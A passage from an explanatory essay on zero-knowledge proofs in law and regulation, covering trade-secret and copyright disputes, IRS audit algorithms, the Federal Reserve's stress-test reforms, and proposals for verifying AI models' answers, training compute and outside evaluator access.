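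This can happen even though each proof is zero-knowledge. Running every check against the same base document, as in the payroll example, stops the defendant from switching lists between questions, but it does not limit what the plaintiff can infer. A judge could limit that by approving a small set of questions in advance.

### When someone must define similarity

A program that counts identical names is easy to write. Comparing the databases is harder if the plaintiff's also contains notes on what each customer likes to buy, because the defendant could have copied the notes and reworded them. An expert would first have to write a program that tests whether two sets of notes are suspiciously similar, and both sides would have to accept it. They could then use any of the three arrangements, with this program in place of the count.

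Disputes over source code work the same way, but need a more technical test. An expert can write the test without seeing either side's secrets, which avoids a problem that arose when Calendar Research accused StubHub of taking its code. The two companies showed confidential information to a neutral expert during settlement talks. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the expert as its own witness, and the court disqualified the expert.

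If a trade secret is spread across handwritten notes and voice recordings, the parties must also digitize these before they can commit to them. The defendant must then give some assurance that it has no other customer records.

Novelty is even harder to prove. An investor may want proof that a start-up's hidden algorithm is new, but no program can compare it with everything ever invented. Bamberger and colleagues suggest proving instead that the algorithm differs sufficiently from each algorithm on a list of known ones. This again depends on an agreed measure of similarity, and it would miss an earlier invention that was not on the list.

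In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) proposed such a measure for copyright. American courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original, but they use several tests to decide. Simple computer measures do not help much. For instance, counting the characters that differ between two texts fails if the copier has rearranged or translated the text.

Their measure of similarity is how much easier it is to produce the disputed work with the original at hand. Each side submits a computer program that outputs the disputed work. The plaintiff's program may use the original, while the defendant's may not use the parts that copyright protects. Each program's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so a short program can't get a low score by searching through a vast number of possibilities. A million steps, for example, add about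 20 bits. The similarity is the defendant's score minus the plaintiff's.

Suppose the defendant's program scores 50,000 bits. If the plaintiff can produce the same work from the original with a program that scores 4,000, the difference of 46,000 bits suggests heavy copying. If the original hardly helps, the plaintiff's program will score almost as high as the defendant's, and the difference will be close to zero. Nobody can calculate the lowest possible score exactly, but each side has a reason to find the lowest-scoring program it can.

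Scheffler and colleagues applied the measure to several landmark cases and found that it agreed with the rulings. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since they already knew how the courts had decided. They also give a cryptographic method that lets the parties compute the result without making anything else public. The court must still decide which parts of the original work are protected by copyright, and whether a defence such as fair use applies. Their framework only partly covers trade secrets, so it does not settle the disputes over notes and source code.

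### Five effects on policy

Even a zero-knowledge proof that works may have effects the parties did not intend. Bamberger and colleagues identify five ways such proofs could alter existing law's balance between secrecy and disclosure.

They call one effect better enforcement. A website that never collects a visitor's name cannot leak it, so she does not have to rely on suing after a leak. But perfect enforcement is not always desirable. The US Supreme Court has treated the fact that trade secrets can leak as one reason state trade secret law can coexist with federal patent law, which gives inventors stronger protection in return for publishing their inventions.

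A firm that relies on technology instead of the law can protect more information than the law would, even from people who would have kept a promise of secrecy. This may harm society, though. Employees who work with a firm's information gain general skills, which the law lets them take to their next job. If firms use proofs to keep information from their own staff, less of this knowledge will spread to the rest of the economy. Auditors may also find it harder to spot mistakes.

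The efficiency gain is easiest to see in deals that involve thousands of contracts. Lawyers now redact the sensitive passages by hand, which is slow and sometimes leads to mistakes. A zero-knowledge proof about the contracts could be cheaper and safer. But the expense of redaction encourages firms to disclose more than they must, so if secrecy becomes cheap, they may withhold information they would otherwise have shared.

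Bamberger and colleagues use "stickiness" to mean that people who use a proof are held to what they committed to at the start. Many companies keep no regular written record of their trade secrets, so a plaintiff can adjust its description of the secret after seeing the defendant's documents. If the plaintiff commits to a description at the outset, it can later prove that its amended claim matches the original one. Stickiness also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. The parties may already be bound by an agreed test of similarity when it gives an absurd result, so Bamberger and colleagues suggest including a way to reopen the agreement.

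Because of the last effect, specificity, the regulator of FST would have had to decide which changes to the program needed a new approval. In banking, somebody would have to put a number on the "sufficient" reserves that the law requires. Writing a rule into software can also change it in ways its drafters did not intend. US law forbids lenders to use certain personal characteristics in their decisions. A lender could use proofs to avoid collecting data on race, but researchers would then find it harder to check whether its loans were discriminatory.

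This concern goes back to *Saving Governance-by-Design* (2018), in which Deirdre Mulligan and Bamberger warned that technical design can settle political questions without anyone noticing. They called for "political visibility", meaning the public and the people affected should be able to see that a design involves a political choice. Specificity helps with this only if those people can read the check program. In a private deal, the two firms may keep the program private, and employees and competitors who lose from the extra secrecy would have no part in the decision.

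Bamberger and colleagues end their policy discussion with four questions for anyone considering a zero-knowledge proof. The customer-list dispute shows how these questions might apply.

1. Once the proof has verified the facts that matter, what is the value of keeping the rest secret? For the plaintiff, it is the 3,800 customers that its competitor does not know about.
2. If the alternative is full disclosure, could the proof cause people to miss something useful, as it probably would have with the hidden function in FST? Someone reading both lists might notice that they contain the same misspelt names, which would be strong evidence of copying.
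3. Is the proof worth the trouble, and who should bear the burden of producing it? When only one side has a secret, the authors think the burden naturally falls on that side. Here both do, so the answer is less clear.
4. Does the proof force a new policy choice, and how should people make it? The court would have to decide whether "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" are the same customer, and how many shared names are enough to suggest theft.

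## Audits of secret algorithms and AI models

Unlike a firm that can walk away from a deal if it dislikes what the other side will prove, a taxpayer cannot refuse an audit. In 2013, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used inappropriate criteria to decide which groups applying for tax-exempt status needed a closer look. One criterion was whether a group's name included keywords such as "tea party", the name of a conservative movement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that IRS employees had flagged all the conservative applicants but fewer than a third of the progressive ones.

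Bamberger and colleagues treat the list of keywords as an algorithm that the public had good reason to check. Publishing it would have helped tax cheats avoid scrutiny, and some people would not trust one government body to audit another. They propose a two-step procedure.

1. An IRS review board publishes a process for certifying audit algorithms. The process might set rules for choosing keywords, or require a trial run on a sample of cases to look for bias.
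2. Every audit comes with a zero-knowledge proof that an algorithm which passed this process selected the case. The algorithm and the data it used stay secret.

For example, the board could assemble 2,000 old applications, half from conservative groups and half from progressive ones, and certify an algorithm only if it flags the two halves at rates within two percentage points of each other. An algorithm that searched for "tea party" but not for a comparable progressive term would probably fail. The IRS then could not produce a valid proof for any audit that depended on that algorithm.

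Each proof covers only one audit, though. If a certified algorithm flags 1,000 groups and officials audit only the 400 whose politics they dislike, all 400 still receive valid proofs. To prevent this, the IRS would also have to prove how many groups the algorithm flagged and account for the 600 it didn't audit.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Much of this procedure comes from earlier work. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for authorities to show that they apply the same rules in every case. The authority makes three commitments: A to its decision rule, B to the data in a particular case, and C to the outcome. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B produces the outcome in C. Anyone can check that A is the same in every case, so officials cannot change the rule to favor or harm particular people.

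The authority has to publish A long before it sees the data. Otherwise, a corrupt tax official could pick a target, guess what her tax return will contain, and write a rule that selects it.

If the agency chooses some audits at random, an official could also cheat by generating many random numbers and keeping the one that picks his target. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest computing all the random choices from a single starting number that no one party controls. The starting number could combine a number that the agency committed to far in advance with one that the taxpayer supplies.

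A court can later order the agency to reveal the rule and the data, and can then check both against the commitments. This partly answers Bloch-Wehba's objection that technical methods cannot replace transparency law, because the commitments preserve evidence that an agency might otherwise alter before a court asked to see it. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a program can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy.

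Agencies often can't assess the program because they bought it from a contractor. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Bamberger explain that developers keep their code secret and that agency staff often lack the skills to assess the code they do see. They add that even the developers may not understand the rules a machine-learning system has derived from data. Bamberger and colleagues respond that the contractor should produce the proof.

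The zero-knowledge approach deals well with the contractor's secrecy, but it helps less when an agency has no technical staff, because someone there still has to decide what the contractor must prove. If the contractor also writes the check program, it chooses the test that its own system has to pass.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The article's other main example of a secret government test is the bank stress test. Every year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps set how much capital, or loss-absorbing money from shareholders, each bank must hold. For years, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret so that banks could not get around the test. The banks' own estimates differed from the official ones, and they argued with the Federal Reserve about the differences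 every year.

Bamberger and colleagues suggested that a bank could prove facts about its investments, such as how volatile they are, without disclosing confidential records. The Federal Reserve, in turn, could prove to the bank that the hidden test had passed a certification process set by a public review board.

The Federal Reserve chose to publish its models instead. In December 2024, it announced that it would revise its stress tests. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued that month for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) sought public comment on the models. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the board had promised more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation" and argued that capital requirements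 should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny".

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comment on any important change. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the reforms on 30 September 2026. The vote was six to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the reforms would weaken the tests and leave banks less resilient, according to 鲍.

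A zero-knowledge proof would not have given the banks what they wanted. The Federal Reserve had argued for publication on the grounds that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital a new line of business would require. A proof that a review board has certified a hidden model would not let a bank calculate that amount or argue that the model is wrong.

The Federal Reserve had also defended for years the secrecy of its models before deciding that it could publish them and still run a useful test. If banks start arranging their investments to suit the published models, that decision will look like a mistake. Until then, the Fed's reversal is a reason to doubt other agencies that insist a test must stay secret.

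### From tax audits to AI models

Bamberger and colleagues wrote about government and commercial algorithms, but other researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI models. An AI model is largely a set of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training to improve the model's answers. In the article's three-step workflow, the weights would be the hidden data, a commitment to them would be the base document, and a benchmark or fairness test would be the check program.

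Reading the code is less useful for machine-learning models than it was for FST, where Adams could find the function that discarded data because a programmer had written it. Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of a machine-learning system contains the method of learning but not the rule that the system learned. Even an auditor with full access would need to run tests to learn how the model behaves, and a zero-knowledge proof can cover the results of those tests.

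Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a hidden model. The company could prove several kinds of facts about it:

- **Training:** the company produced the weights by running a stated procedure on a committed set of data, for instance one without any medical records.
- **Properties of the model:** the model decides at least 95 per cent of an auditor's test claims correctly, or approves men and women at similar rates.
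- **A single answer:** the model that the auditor certified is the one that rejected this customer's claim.

A customer needs the proof about her own claim because the company could otherwise certify a careful model and then use a cheaper one. The proof attached to each tax audit guards against the same kind of substitution.

Luck and colleagues found in July 2026 that many certification schemes rely on assumptions that may not hold in practice, so a model can have a valid certificate and still behave very differently in use.

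### What the proofs cost

A proof about an AI model's answer must cover all the arithmetic behind it, which for a large model means billions of operations per word. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, but a model's weights are usually fractions, so engineers round the weights and approximate some of the steps before they prove anything. The company must then either give customers the rounded model or show that the rounding makes no important difference. This is the FST regulator's problem of deciding what counts as the same program.

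In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove that an answer came from a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Qu and colleagues presented zkGPT, which could do the same for GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019, in less than 25 seconds.

At 15 minutes per answer, proving the answers to a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take one machine 250 hours. That may be acceptable for an annual audit, especially with several machines, but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives. The company could instead commit to all its answers and then prove 500 that a regulator picks at random. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in every hundred, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

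Training takes much more computing to prove, because it repeats similar calculations many times and changes the weights each time. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system called Kaizen in 2024 and tried it on an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. The proof was only 1.6 megabytes however long the training lasted, but the prover needed about 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

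### Proofs that cover every case

Model checking, an older technique from software engineering, covers every possible sequence of events in a system, whereas a benchmark covers only the cases that somebody put into it. The "model" is a description of the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and it need not involve AI. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to prove the result of such a check while keeping the system secret.

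One of their examples concerns the claim that a computer never waits forever when it tries to connect to another. The first computer sends a request and waits for a reply. If none comes, it tries again with a longer limit. It waits at most 63 clock ticks the first time, 127 the second and 255 the third, then gives up.

To prove this, the prover assigns each state a whole number that is an upper limit on the waiting that can still follow. At the start, the number might be 445, the sum of the three limits. It must never rise, and it must fall with every tick of waiting. Since it cannot fall below zero, the waiting has to end. The claim and the numbers are public, but a commitment hides the moves between states. The zero-knowledge proof shows that every move follows the rules for the numbers.

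Berrang and colleagues built two versions. The first works for any system with a finite number of states and handled about 4,000 states within two hours. Its proof is tiny, with two elements of a mathematical group whatever the system's size, but doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the prover's work. The second handled about two million states, but it works only for systems that a programmer can describe with simple linear rules. The public numbers can also reveal something about the hidden system, and Berrang and colleagues leave open how to choose them safely.

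The tests covered network protocols and a scheduling program, but no AI models. A large language model is far too complex for either version. A more realistic use would be to check the ordinary software around an AI model, such as code that must never send a payment before a person has approved it.

### Proving how much computation went into training

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure matters to regulators because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the details of a training run are valuable to competitors, so a developer that wants to prove such a claim faces a verification dilemma.

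Suppose Anthropic wanted to prove the claim for one model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. Anthropic could commit to N and D and prove, with little computation, that 6 × N × D is below 10^26 without revealing either number. But this would not prove that N and D describe a real model, because Anthropic could commit to any two numbers that are small enough.

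To connect the proof to the model, Anthropic would also have to commit to the training code, the data, the starting weights, the final weights and a series of snapshots in between. The check program would repeat the training, count the operations, and output "ok" if the run ended at the committed final weights with a count below 10^26. Judging by Kaizen's speed, proving a whole run this way would be far too slow. The verifier could instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random and ask for a proof of the training between them, but even that would take a great deal of computation for a large model.

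The parties would also need to agree on which computation to count. SB 53 includes computation used for later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A developer might also have used a lot of computation for failed experiments or for generating training data with another model.

Even a perfect proof could not rule out an unreported training run. It would show that one run under the limit leads to the committed weights, but other runs could also have contributed to them. A developer could first train a much larger model in secret and then use its answers as training data for the smaller one, and the larger run would not appear in the committed record. The tax audits had a similar weakness, since valid proofs for 400 audits revealed nothing about the 600 groups that officials had not audited.

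A large training run is hard to hide physically, however. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. An inspector could compare the company's chips and electricity bills with the runs it has reported. She would need access to its data centres and records, and would have to be sure she had found all the data centres.

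### Letting evaluators in

AI companies began giving outsiders more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

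In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The companies set these terms themselves. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

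The main argument for giving an evaluator access is that she can find problems nobody thought to ask about, as Adams did when he read the FST code. With enough freedom inside the company, she can ask engineers about other training runs and follow up on answers that seem odd. She can also judge things that no check program could measure, such as whether managers take safety warnings seriously. She can start work on the largest models now, without waiting for faster proofs.

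Outsiders have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator has to trust that the company has shown her what matters. Someone who reads a METR report cannot check what is behind a redaction. A small team of evaluators also cannot confirm that each customer gets answers from the model they examined. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm this, and a foreign government that distrusts American evaluators could check the proof with its own software. Proofs also avoid the risk of theft or leaks that comes with giving more people access to the weights.

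A company could combine outside audits with zero-knowledge proofs. METR's staff could confirm that a commitment matches the model Anthropic actually runs, as the outside auditor did for the payroll. Anthropic could then prove facts about that model to people who have no access to the company. For instance, if it redacted the size of a training run from METR's report, it could prove that the figure was below 10^26 operations. METR could confirm that the figure was genuine and say whether it had found any other runs. The auditors in Illinois could do the same from 2028. But developers will have little reason to pay for proofs unless regulators or customers ask for them.
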